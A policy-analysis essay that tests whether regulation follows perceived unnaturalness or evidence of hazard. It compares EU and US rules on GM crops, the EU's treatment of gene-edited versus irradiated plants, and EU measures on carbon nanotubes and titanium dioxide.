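In 2015 the EU changed the law so that countries no longer needed evidence of harm to ban a GM crop. Under Directive 2015/412, a government can ask for its territory to be left out of an authorisation, or ban an approved crop afterwards, on grounds including land use, town planning, social and economic effects, and public policy. This is clear evidence that European strictness does not depend on hazard, since a government can now ban a crop that EFSA considers safe. It is weaker evidence about the role of perceived unnaturalness, which is not a listed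 ground, although "public policy" is broad enough to include it.

Disgust also does not easily explain why EU law lets companies import GM crops for people to eat but obstructs farmers who want to grow them. The EU may allow imports because much of the imported crop feeds animals, so shoppers rarely come across it.

### The evidence of harm

No government or major scientific body has found that the approved GM crops are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. EFSA has repeatedly issued favourable opinions on them, and the countries with bans have found no new risks, although they had the strongest reason to look. Both are good evidence that these crops are no more dangerous. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also found no substantiated evidence of a difference in risk to human health.

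This record applies to the crops that regulators have assessed, and a future crop could be different. The FDA warned in 1992 that virtually all breeding techniques, including traditional breeding, can have unexpected effects.

The effects on farming are more mixed and differ between the two traits. Insect-resistant crops have done well. In *Genetically Engineered Crops and Pesticides*, a review, Moschini and Perry (2026) conclude that these crops have lastingly reduced insecticide use, and that neighbouring farms also benefit because there are fewer pests across the region. Some pests are now becoming resistant to them. In the studies collected by Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues (2026) in *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate*, yield gains from insect resistance average about 10% for corn and 25% for cotton.

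Herbicide-tolerant crops have a worse record. At first they let farmers replace several weedkillers with glyphosate, which is less toxic than many of the alternatives. But spraying the same chemical year after year favoured the few weeds that could survive it. An earlier review by the USDA Economic Research Service attributed resistant weeds to overreliance on glyphosate. Moschini and Perry found that farmers have since gone back to using several herbicides, which raised costs and in some cases reversed the earlier environmental gains. The yield evidence is also weaker for soybeans, the main herbicide-tolerant crop, and some studies found no gain.

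Resistant weeds are the best-documented harm linked to GM crops, but they result from how farmers use a weedkiller. A conventionally bred crop that tolerated glyphosate would cause the same problem but would not need a GMO authorisation in Europe. Neither the US nor the EU system is aimed at this harm. In its petition process, USDA assesses whether the plant is a pest, while EU rules put a GM cotton that reduces spraying in the same category as a GM soybean that depends on it.

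### Public opinion on both sides

European opinion turned sharply against GM food in the late 1990s. These are the percentages opposed in some of the countries covered by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, as Mohorčich reports them:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 69 | 70 |
| Greece | 51 | 81 |
| France | 46 | 65 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 |
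| Belgium | 28 | 53 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 |

National policies roughly follow these figures. The governments of Austria, Greece and Luxembourg were among the first to obstruct approvals. Spain, where there was far less opposition, grew 116,306 hectares of MON 810 in 2012, more than any other EU country. Pests may explain part of this difference, because MON 810 is only worth planting where the insect it kills is a problem.

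Americans were less worried at the time. In 1995 support for GM technology was as high as 73%. The share of consumers who said they would be less likely to buy food modified to resist insects rose only from 23% in 1997 to 27% in 1999, and about half said they would be more likely to buy it. The survey questions differ too much from the European ones for a direct comparison, but American opinion clearly changed less.

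American opposition was much wider by the time of Scott and colleagues' survey, described earlier, in which nearly half of participants wanted a ban whatever the benefits. Yet the FDA still only invites companies to consult it. Widespread moral opposition to GM food has therefore not been enough to produce strict food law in the United States.

The order of events makes this comparison a weaker test of whether public attitudes shape regulation. The United States settled its policy between 1986 and 1992, when few Americans had an opinion about GM food, and changing an established system is harder than designing a new one. Public unease may have had some effect since then, as the disclosure rule places an extra legal requirement on GM food specifically.

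Unease about GM food has also affected what American companies sell. In 1999 food companies including Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz stopped using GM ingredients for fear of a backlash. Restaurant chains worried about their french fries, and the GM potato of that time disappeared from the market. Barbosa and colleagues note that herbicide-tolerant wheat never went on sale because of concerns about export markets. Several of the products that failed were foods that people eat fairly directly, whereas Americans mostly consume corn and soybeans as oil, syrup or meat from animals fed on them. This pattern, which arose without a ban, is what one would expect if people disliked the idea of eating GM food.

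### Trust as a rival explanation

Many accounts of Europe's reaction to GM crops start with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a form of the disease from it. GM ingredients began to arrive in European shops at about the same time, and the same kinds of officials and experts said they were safe.

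The timing fits this explanation, and so does the 1999 declaration, in which ministers spoke of restoring public trust. The declaration is the most direct evidence in this case of what lawmakers were thinking. But the explanation has several weaknesses.

BSE could at most help to explain the rise in opposition that followed the announcement. It cannot explain why the EU chose a process-based law, because Directive 90/220 was adopted six years earlier. It also does not explain which countries were most opposed, since the crisis was centred on Britain, where 33% of people opposed GM food in 1996, less than half the Austrian figure.

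British shoppers did not reject GM food straight away. In 1996 the company Zeneca launched a tomato paste in Britain and voluntarily labelled it as made from "genetically altered tomatoes". That summer, a few months after the BSE announcement, the paste outsold all its competitors. So neither distrust after BSE nor the product's unnaturalness was enough to put people off, at least when the company was open about the technology and presented it as a selling point. Sales of one product in one summer don't show what the wider public thought, since people who objected could buy another brand.

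It's also hard to separate the effect of BSE from ideas about nature. The disease spread because farmers fed their cattle meal made from the remains of other cattle, which many people found unnatural as well as dangerous. The crisis could have made Europeans more suspicious of both regulators and unnatural farming, and opinion polls that only ask whether people oppose GM food can't distinguish between these effects.

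Retailers probably mattered as much as regulators. After the British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, nearly every large European supermarket chain and food manufacturer followed, according to Mohorčich, who draws mainly on a book by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro. A few big chains dominated European food retailing and competed fiercely on perceived quality, so none wanted to be the last one selling GM food. They could also buy non-GM ingredients easily. In the United States, processors and grain handlers held more of the power in the food industry, and they were less exposed to campaigners. Once the supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients, European politicians had less reason to fear that the food industry would object if they blocked approvals.

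Distrust of the companies added to this. European food businesses came to see the American firm Monsanto as arrogant. Campaigners had been organising against patents on living things since the 1980s, and in 1995 they persuaded the European Parliament to reject a directive on biotechnology patents, though it passed a modified version two years later. Media attention may also have contributed. A study by the social psychologist George Gaskell found that opposition grew after press coverage increased, whether or not the coverage was negative.

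The main traits of GM crops help farmers control pests and weeds, and shoppers see no difference in taste or price. This lack of benefit can't explain why Europe and the United States diverged, because American shoppers saw no more benefit than European ones. It may explain why European politicians lost so little support by refusing GM food. Some people argue that it is also why Europeans rejected GM food. Medicine seems to support this argument, since GM microbes make most of the world's insulin and the public has consistently accepted medical biotechnology more readily than GM food.

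Mohorčich concludes that unnaturalness alone does not cause a widespread backlash, and that the danger is greatest when it combines with other concerns, such as corporate control of food. The history supports this fairly well, although it is one case told mostly through the work of two scholars, and we cannot know how the 1990s would have gone without BSE. Trust, the supermarkets and the veto points in the EU's procedure explain the difference between Europe and the United States better than unnaturalness does. Unnaturalness may still help to explain why people came to distrust GM food in particular, when a loss of faith in food regulators could have turned them against pesticides or additives instead.

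### Scores

| Measure | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived unnaturalness | High | High |
| Evidence of hazard, eating | Low | Low |
| Evidence of hazard, farming | Medium | Medium |
| Stringency for food | 3 | 2 |
| Stringency for planting | 3, or 4 where a country has banned it | 3 for most commercial crops |

The American score for unnaturalness is based on Rozin's finding about inserted genes and the later surveys of moral opposition. The European score is less certain because the closest evidence is the Swiss potato study, which had mixed results.

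The hazard scores are the same for the European Union and the United States because the crops are the same. The farming score is medium because of herbicide-resistant weeds, and it would be low for insect-resistant crops alone.

The United States scores 3 for planting because USDA reviews each new GM crop that counts as a regulated article, and the EPA requires registration of most plants that make their own pesticide. A GM plant that falls outside both categories is subject only to the food rules, which score 2 because of the disclosure requirement. During the European standstill, the EU's score for new products was in effect a 4.

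The two systems are at most one step apart on these scores, but much further apart in practice. An American developer whose plant is not a pest has a legal right to be released from regulation. A European developer can satisfy EFSA and still wait years for a vote, then face a national ban that requires no evidence of harm. Perceived unnaturalness and evidence of hazard are about the same in both places, so neither can explain this gap.

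## Gene-edited plants and irradiated seeds in European law

The European Union and the United States differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what led to their different laws on GM crops. Irradiated seeds and gene-edited plants allow a closer comparison, because the same EU institutions regulate both for the same voters. The law on them also makes naturalness an explicit test.

### A definition that refers to nature

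Directive 2001/18 (consolidated text, European Union, 2019) defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Recombination is the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, which happens when a plant makes pollen and egg cells.

The definition does not mention harm, so a plant with a harmless change is a GMO if the change could not have come from mating or recombination, while a poisonous plant from an ordinary cross is not. The Directive also lists techniques that always count as genetic modification, such as inserting DNA assembled outside the organism, and techniques that never count, such as doubling a plant's chromosomes, which breeders usually do with a chemical.

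Mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of mutations, fits the Directive's definition of a GMO awkwardly. Mutations arise in nature all the time, for example from sunlight, as the plant scientist Jürgen Kleine-Vehn points out in AlphaGalileo's *Plant scientist explains the impact of the EU’s new gene-editing rules*, but the definition mentions only mating and recombination. The annex that exempts mutagenesis resolves this by treating its products as GMOs that are exempt from the Directive's obligations. The "long safety record" behind the exemption comes from recital 17, one of the introductory clauses that explain the law's purpose in the European Union's official text.

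A plant faces the full GMO rules if its breeders changed it in a way that does not happen in nature and used a technique without a long record of use.

### What irradiation and editing do to DNA

Breeders irradiate seeds with gamma rays or neutrons, or soak them in chemicals that damage DNA. They then grow thousands of plants and cross the few useful ones with established varieties. This removes some of the unwanted mutations, but the breeders rarely know what others remain.

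CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, uses a short guide molecule that matches a chosen stretch of DNA. The guide leads an enzyme there to cut it. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or gaining a few nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), which can switch off a gene. To get the tool into the plant, developers usually must grow whole plants from cells in a dish, a process called tissue culture, which causes mutations of its own.

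Guotian Li and colleagues sequenced 1,504 rice lines from neutron-irradiated seed in 2017 and found an average of 61 mutations per line. Xu Tang and colleagues sequenced gene-edited rice in 2018 and found that tissue culture had caused roughly 100 to 150 single-letter changes per plant, plus 30 to 80 small insertions and deletions. The editing tool itself cut in the wrong place with only one of the 15 guides they tested.

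The two counts come from different plants and methods, so they can be compared only roughly. Neutrons also cause large deletions that can remove several genes at once, and a simple count understates this damage. Still, although editing is precise at its target, the whole procedure is not obviously cleaner than irradiation.

ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of genetic engineering, makes a stronger claim in *Slovak Academy of Science support of NGT Regulation*. It cites a study in which rice plants after one round of CRISPR editing had several times more unintended mutations than plants after three rounds of natural reproduction. Most of these mutations, too, came from tissue culture and from inserting the editing tool. But the study compared editing with natural reproduction, not with the radiation and chemical treatments that the Directive exempts. Breeders also use tissue culture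 on plants that are not GMOs, and this does not bring those plants under GMO rules.

### The 2018 ruling and the long safety record

Court of Justice case C-528/16 began when the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups challenged France's exemption for plants bred by mutagenesis. Defenders of the exemption argued that targeted mutations resemble spontaneous or random ones, and that breeders can remove unintended mutations by crossing, according to the law firm Bristows' *Are organisms that are the product of mutagenesis subject to the GMO*. The French court was unsure how large the risks of the new techniques were, but thought they might partly resemble those of transgenesis, the insertion of genes from species that cannot cross with the plant. It asked the EU court how to interpret the Directive.

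The annex exempts "mutagenesis" without giving a date or listing methods, so read literally, the exemption covered gene editing. The Court instead read it together with recital 17 and concluded that lawmakers had meant to exempt only techniques with a long safety record when they wrote the Directive in 2001.

The Court of Justice of the European Union was interpreting a law and did not find that edited plants are dangerous. It also did not find that irradiated ones are safe, since it added that member states may themselves regulate the older techniques.

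In a second case, in 2023, the Court considered whether the exemption covers random mutagenesis of plant cells in a dish instead of whole plants or seeds. It ruled that the effects of cell culture as such do not justify withholding the exemption. So cell culture, which causes most of the unintended mutations in edited rice, is not by itself a reason for strict regulation under EU law.

### The 2026 Regulation

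The European Commission concluded in 2021 that GMO law was unsuitable for many gene-edited plants, partly because it was hard to enforce. The law depends on how breeders made a plant, but no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA.

Regulation 2026/1388 covers plants from "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), which include targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the plant's own species and any species that can be crossed with it. Transgenic plants stay under the old law. The European Parliament and Council divided NGT plants into category 1, which will count as conventional, and category 2, which covers all the rest.

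To qualify for category 1, a plant must meet numerical criteria in an annex:

- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides at a time, but may delete any number.
- Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes, not counting changes in non-coding stretches or in the sequences that control the gene.
- Cisgenesis may insert, replace or rearrange longer sequences that already exist in the gene pool. It may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting combination already occurs in that gene pool.
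- The total may not exceed 20 changes per copy of the genome. If p is the number of copies, the limit is 20 × p, which gives 80 for a potato with four copies and 120 for bread wheat with six.

The benchmark for "conventional" is broad, because the gene pool includes species that breeders can cross only with laboratory help. In embryo rescue, for example, they remove a hybrid embryo that would die in the seed and grow it in a dish. The criterion on interrupted genes has a basis in hazard, because EFSA concluded that rearranged genes can create new hazards that exact copies do not.

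Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1, whatever their DNA looks like. EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* reports that Parliament asked for this exclusion. According to the recitals, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, "regardless of the breeding technique", and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. The exclusion is based on hazard, but it applies only to edited plants, so it does not cover a herbicide-tolerant crop from irradiated seed.

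The organic rules treat gene-edited and irradiated plants differently without citing any danger. Organic farmers may use varieties from older mutagenesis, but not category 1 plants, because the fit between the new techniques and organic principles "requires further consideration". Accidental traces of category 1 plants do not break the rule. The Commission must later evaluate how these plants affect the organic sector, including how organic operators and consumers perceive them. This is the clearest place in the Regulation where lawmakers gave weight to what people think of a method. Organic producers also have a commercial reason to keep the method out, since many of their customers pay extra to avoid GMOs.

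According to the European Commission, the Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only two years later. The delay gives the Commission time to specify, among other things, what developers must submit to prove category 1 status. Work on a code of conduct for plant patents started at once, because small breeders feared that large companies' patents would shut them out.

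Lawmakers considered more than naturalness. The trade publication AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) notes that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long championed the principle of judging plants by their genetic characteristics. National governments were also divided. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques* reports that Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the text in April 2026. Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Austria objected that giving up all risk assessment for category 1 contradicts the precautionary principle, and that consumers have a right to information. Austria and Hungary had also banned the GM maize MON 810, so opposition to the reform partly overlapped with opposition to the earlier crops.

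### One cabbage under both sets of rules

The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson was growing an edited cabbage when the Court ruled in 2018, and he photographed it before and after the ruling. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes his comment on the photographs: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

If the edit was a small deletion that switched off one gene, the simplest kind of edit, the cabbage is a GMO without an exemption under the current rules. Jansson needs official consent to plant it outdoors, and a company must go through the full authorisation procedure to sell it.

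From July 2028, the cabbage's category depends on several checks. The plant must not contain leftover DNA from the editing tool. A deletion may be of any length. The cabbage has one genetic change, within the limits of three per gene and 40 for a plant with two genome copies. Its new trait is neither herbicide tolerance nor insecticide production. The cabbage therefore belongs in category 1.

To plant the cabbage in a trial, Jansson would send DNA data and patent information to the Swedish authority, which has 30 working days to report. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and if none does, the authority decides within 10 working days. The process takes about eleven weeks, and officials carry out no risk assessment. Sellers must label the seeds "NGT-1", and the plant is listed in a public database, but shoppers would see no label on the cabbage.

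Small changes to the example alter the result. The table gives the EU-level score on the 0 to 4 stringency scale, leaving aside national bans:

| Version of the cabbage | Until July 2028 | From July 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation causes the deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Editing causes the same deletion | 3 | 2 |
| Radiation produces herbicide tolerance | 0 | 0 |
| Editing produces herbicide tolerance | 3 | 3 |
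| Scientists insert a bacterial gene | 3 | 3 |

Category 1 scores 2 because the authority checks the plant before planting, but only against a list of criteria. Ordinary seed and food law applies to every version.

The law would treat a herbicide-tolerant plant made by gene editing differently from one made by irradiation, even though the weeds and the spraying would be the same. Naturalness cannot easily explain this, since radiation is no more natural than editing. A more likely reason is that lawmakers were writing new rules for edited plants and left the old exemption for irradiated ones alone.

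### Monaco's argument that the law follows consumer biases

Monaco draws on research that groups consumers' reactions to new foods into three mental shortcuts. People judge a food by how it makes them feel, which favours familiar foods. They assume that natural is better, so they worry less about bacteria than about unproven harm from gene editing. They also rely on their trust in the producer instead of assessing the product.

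Monaco then compares these shortcuts with the two main triggers, unnaturalness and novelty, and objects that the GMO definition ignores the properties of the individual organism. He suggests that the shortcuts could have entered the law because legislators, like ordinary people, use them, or because legislators direct limited resources to whatever worries the public. He concludes that the triggers catch too many harmless products, and favours identifying risky genetic changes by the traits they produce.

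The second route, public pressure, can hardly have shaped the definition, because Directive 90/220 already used it in 1990, years before European opinion turned against GM food. Public pressure may have helped to keep that wording in place in 2001, and legislators may still have shared the bias from the start.

The mutagenesis exemption is also hard to explain with a simple version of his argument, because if unnaturalness alone had driven the law, irradiated plants would have faced strict rules too. Familiarity fits the exemption better, and so does the high cost that farmers and breeders would have faced if varieties already in the fields had been regulated. In the Swiss study described earlier, people rated mutagenesis about as unnatural as gene editing, so lawmakers were not copying public opinion about the two methods.

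### Whether long use or natural origin is evidence of safety

Defenders of the law can reply that its triggers are reasonable evidence and not just bias, and they have a fair case for long use. Breeders used random mutagenesis for decades "without apparently creating any identifiable risks", according to a background note from the horticultural producers' association AIPH. An international database lists more than 3,000 mutant varieties. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n cases show no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 3/n at 95% confidence, which is less than one in 1,000 for 3,000 varieties.

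This calculation assumes that people would have noticed any harm. They would notice acute poisoning, but a slight effect on long-term health could go undetected, since shoppers cannot tell which foods come from irradiated seed and no authority tracks who eats them. The record is therefore strong evidence against obvious harm but only weak evidence against subtle harm.

The case for natural origin depends on what makes a plant risky. Conventional breeding can produce a dangerous plant. Growers in the United States had to give up the Lenape potato around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. But if risk comes from the DNA change rather than the method, an edited plant with the same DNA as a conventional one is as safe. The record of conventional breeding then applies to it, and a GMO authorisation would add nothing.

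The difficulty is that a category 1 plant need not match any plant that has ever existed, as long as it could have arisen. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, noted in its *Response to Defra consultation on genetic technologies* (2021) that breeding could in theory produce any combination of variants within a species, but that some outcomes are extremely unlikely. In plants, a given DNA letter mutates in about one in 100 million copies per generation, so two particular letters would both change in the same generation in only about one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) copies. Breeders can collect such changes one at a time, but collecting 40 particular changes could take longer than any breeding programme lasts.

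Critics conclude that the numerical limits have no scientific basis. A summary of ENSSER's 2025 paper *Combining AI and new genomic techniques to ‘fine-tune’ plants* states that no threshold number of mutations can show that an edited plant belongs with conventional ones. That is probably right, since a single mutation can raise the level of a toxin while 40 can have no noticeable effect. But the same is true of irradiated plants, which have no limit, so it does not justify stricter rules for editing alone. EFSA found in 2020 that simple edits posed no new hazards compared with conventional breeding. Novel food law still requires a safety assessment for any category 1 food whose composition has changed significantly.

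The argument from long use is weakest for wild plants, because nobody has decades of experience with forests of mutated trees. The Regulation covers wild species as well as crops, and the policy brief *For a science-based regulation of plants from new genetic techniques* (2024) objects to deregulating edited wild species, including trees and algae.

Heinemann, Paull and colleagues (2021) argue in *Differentiated impacts of human interventions on nature* that what matters is the scale at which people use a technology, not whether a change could occur in nature. In a companion article on the academic news site The Conversation, they point out that gene technology lets more people produce more modified organisms, more quickly and in more places, and that any chance of harm grows with that use. They add that nobody would deregulate nuclear bombs on the grounds that uranium also decays in nature.

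Their argument can be written roughly as:

expected harm = number of varieties × chance that a variety is harmful × harm done if it is

Resemblance to nature bears only on how likely each variety is to be harmful. If editing produced ten times as many new varieties as conventional breeding, each equally risky, the expected number of harmful ones would still be ten times as high. The Court made a similar point in 2018, noting that the new techniques produce varieties "at a rate out of all proportion" to the older ones, in the words of the legal news service SCC Online.

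This is a sound criticism of the category 1 test, because officials ignore scale when they verify a plant's status, but assessors must consider the scale of release for category 2. The argument does not show that edited plants need stricter rules than other plants. Any faster breeding method would raise the number of varieties, and total harm rises only if the new varieties add to existing ones or are riskier than those they replace. The comparison with bombs also fails for a single plant, because a bomb concentrates a process that is slow in nature, while an edited cabbage behaves like a conventional one with the same DNA.

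ENSSER's *CRISPR position statement* (2023) contrasts the large-scale release of edited crops with mutations in nature and in conventional breeding. This difference in scale holds for natural mutations, but farmers also plant successful conventional varieties over huge areas.

Heinemann and colleagues want regulators to act at "critical control points", stages where growing use could turn a safe activity into a risky one. Two examples are just before an organism leaves the laboratory and when editing materials are sold to almost anyone. A rule based on scale would be harder to write than the present one, and officials would have to decide how much use is too much. But it would not depend on ideas about nature. If lawmakers applied it consistently, it would also cover a very popular irradiated variety.

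### Scores

| Measure | Irradiated or chemically mutated plants | Gene-edited plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived unnaturalness | Medium | Medium |
| Evidence of hazard | Low | Low, with a shorter record |
| EU stringency until July 2028 | 0 | 3, or 4 where a country has banned one |
| EU stringency from July 2028 | 0 | 2 for category 1; 3 or 4 for category 2 |

The unnaturalness scores rest mainly on the Swiss potato study. Its equal rating is less informative than it looks, because the participants rated mutagenesis after researchers had described it to them. Most Europeans have probably never heard that breeders irradiate seeds, and people cannot press their governments to regulate a practice they do not know about. The gap of three steps therefore fits novelty and public attention better than perceived unnaturalness, even though the legal definition is about nature.

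## Engineered nanomaterials

European law has been strict about edited plants that show little evidence of hazard. Nanomaterials test the opposite case, because some cause cancer in laboratory animals but most people have no strong feelings about them. If regulation is stricter for technologies that seem unnatural, we would expect lawmakers to leave nanomaterials largely alone.

Nanotechnology never caused a public fight like the one over GM crops, but the EU has had rules specific to nanomaterials since 2009. For some uses, a company needs approval before it can sell nanomaterials.

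### What changes at small sizes

A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nm wide. Nanomaterials usually have at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nm. Engineered nanomaterials are the ones people make on purpose, such as silver particles that kill bacteria on fabric or carbon tubes that strengthen plastics.

Size changes behaviour mainly through surface area. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, and small pieces have far more surface for the same amount of material. If someone cuts a cube of one cubic centimetre into smaller cubes with sides of length a, the total surface is:

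surface = 6 cm³ / a

A cube 1 cm wide has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. If it were cut into cubes 10 nm wide, their total surface area would be 600 square metres, more than the area of two tennis courts.

Particle size also affects how a material interacts with light. Titanium dioxide particles of about 250 nm scatter visible light so well that paint makers use them as a white pigment. At 20 or 30 nm they are nearly transparent but still block ultraviolet light, which makes them useful in sunscreen. Very small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot, such as the air sacs deep in the lungs.

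A safety test on the ordinary form of a substance can be a poor guide to the safety of its nanoscale form. But nanomaterials are not dangerous as a class, because hazard depends on chemistry, shape and how long a material lasts in the body, all of which vary widely among nanomaterials.

### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder whose wall is a single layer of carbon atoms. Multi-walled tubes have several such cylinders, one inside another. Some nanotubes are long, thin, stiff and durable, like asbestos fibres. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Long fibres are the most dangerous, probably because the immune cells that clear away debris cannot fully engulf them.

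In 2008 Craig Poland of the University of Edinburgh and his colleagues tested whether carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, they injected mice with two samples of long nanotubes, two of short ones, and both long and short asbestos fibres. They injected these into the abdominal cavity, whose lining resembles that of the chest. Long fibres of either material caused strong inflammation and granulomas, which are scar-like clumps of immune cells. Short fibres had little effect. The experiment showed that long nanotubes can injure this lining, but it did not test whether inhaled nanotubes would reach the chest lining, and it ended too soon to find any cancer.

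Kasai, Umeda and colleagues (2016), in *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats*, tested inhalation. They used MWNT-7, a long, straight type of tube made by the Japanese company Mitsui. Groups of 50 male and 50 female rats breathed it for six hours a day, five days a week, for two years. These are the numbers that developed lung carcinomas:

| Nanotubes in the air (mg/m³) | Males (of 50) | Females (of 50) |
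| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |

This is strong evidence that MWNT-7 causes lung cancer in rats. However, cancers became more common only at 200 times the limit of 0.001 mg/m³ that the US workplace safety institute NIOSH recommends for workers. The rats did not develop mesothelioma in the chest. In a later study, *Two-year intermittent exposure of a multiwalled carbon nanotube by intratracheal instillation*, researchers put the same material into rats' windpipes every four weeks for two years. At the higher dose, the rats developed significantly more lung tumours and also mesotheliomas.

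Kasai and colleagues knew of no study reporting harm in workers or consumers, but this is little reassurance because the industry is young and asbestos cancers typically appear decades after exposure.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assessed carbon nanotubes in October 2014. The Synergist's *IARC Monograph Evaluates Carbon Nanotubes, Silicon Carbide* (2017) reports that it put one type, MWNT-7, in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". According to *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible*, the essential evidence was an experiment on mice that breathed the tubes for three weeks. Lung tumours developed in 13 of 56 mice that breathed clean air and 13 of 49 that breathed nanotubes, almost no difference. Among other mice, which were first injected with a cancer-causing chemical, tumours developed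 in 28 of 54 without nanotubes and 38 of 42 with them. The tubes seemed to promote cancers that something else had started.

The EU went further than IARC. Its law divides carcinogens into known (category 1A), presumed (1B) and suspected (2). The European Commission put a group of multi-walled tubes in category 1B for inhalation, in an annex to the EU's chemical labelling rules. This took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. The group covers tubes between 30 nm and 3 micrometres (3,000 nm) thick, at least 5 micrometres long and more than three times as long as they are thick.

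The Japanese industry group NBCI (2022) had objected that tubes with the same name can differ greatly in shape and properties, and that only MWNT-7 deserved a cancer label, in the weaker category 2. This is a fair point about the evidence, since most of the long-term experiments used MWNT-7. But officials defined the group by length and thickness, the features that make fibres dangerous, rather than by name. The group includes tubes up to 30 times as thick as the usual limit for a nanomaterial and excludes those thinner than 30 nm, which are certainly nanomaterials. This product-based risk trigger follows hazard more closely than anything in EU plant law.

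The label also has legal consequences. In January 2026 the European Commission notified the World Trade Organization of a draft regulation that would stop companies selling recently classified carcinogens to the general public (CDX, *EU Proposes New Restrictions on CMR Substances Under REACH*, 2026). Professional users could still buy them. An April draft from the Commission includes the nanotubes.

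### Titanium dioxide in food and in the air

Europe's best-known dispute over small particles concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. Until 2022 it was also used in EU foods such as chewing gum and icing, under the code E171.

In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the food additive E171 (titanium dioxide) safe. It could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, so it could not set a safe daily intake. The EU banned the additive in January 2022 and gave companies six months to stop using it; France had already suspended it in 2020. Authorities in Britain and Canada looked at much of the same evidence in 2022 and saw no reason for a ban. EFSA had not found proof of harm, and the authorities differed over how to respond to the gap in the evidence of safety.

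Perceived unnaturalness is a poor explanation for this ban. Many synthetic colourings remain legal in the EU, and food colouring was among the hazards that worried Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants least. The additive was easy to give up, though, because it only made food whiter.

The cancer label on titanium dioxide concerned a different danger, breathing in the powder. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), a French agency proposed category 1B in 2016. The risk committee of ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, preferred category 2, which the Commission adopted in 2019 for powder in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers and other companies sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the label in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August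 2025.

The case depended on a study of rats that had inhaled large amounts of the powder. If a rat's lungs take in more dust than they can clear, even a fairly harmless dust may cause tumours, so the committee had to estimate how full the lungs were. It calculated the dust's volume from its mass using the density of solid titanium dioxide, but the particles stick together in loose clumps with gaps between them. If the clumps are half as dense as the solid, they fill twice the space, and the lungs were more overloaded than the committee thought.

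The Court of Justice held that the General Court had overstepped its role by deciding for itself which density was right, but agreed that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. The judges objected to how the committee had assessed the study, not to the use of rats instead of humans, which Personal Care Insights' *EU court confirms decision to remove titanium dioxide powder’s carcinogen classification* gives as the flaw. They did not find that the powder is safe to breathe. The legal scholar Bailleux points out that the Court of Justice also left open what counts as an "intrinsic" property of a substance. If tumours come from the sheer quantity of dust in the lungs, it is debatable whether titanium dioxide itself causes cancer.

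Neither measure was specific to nanomaterials. The 10-micrometre limit is 100 times the upper bound of the nanoscale, and at most about half of the particles in E171 are nanoscale. In both cases officials reacted strictly to uncertain evidence of hazard.

### What the public and the experts thought

In 2009 Terre Satterfield and her colleagues combined 22 surveys of public opinion about nanotechnology. The surveys came from North America, Europe and Japan, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk by three to one. Nanotechnology did not seem risky to people who knew little about it, as new technologies often do. The researchers were also surprised that 44% of people had no opinion. Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech* stressed how easily such views could change.

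*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a Cultural Cognition Project experiment with 1,850 people, suggests that more information would not simply have increased support for nanotechnology. Participants' reactions to balanced information depended on their cultural values. Pollsters had noticed that people who knew more about the technology liked it better, and some concluded that familiarity would increase public support, but people who already like technology may be more likely to read about it.

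*More people likely to accept nano than GM, say researchers*, by Halliday, describes a 2008 review of food studies by Michael Siegrist, a Swiss researcher on consumer behaviour. Physical changes such as grinding did not make a food seem less natural, while inserting a gene from another species made it seem less natural than any other change did. Siegrist expected that people would not see nanotechnology food as tampering with nature, so few would have a moral reason to oppose it. He based this prediction on research into other foods, not on measurements of how natural nano foods seem. Other surveys found that acceptance fell the closer an application came to the body, so people were probably less willing to accept nanotechnology in food than in computer chips.

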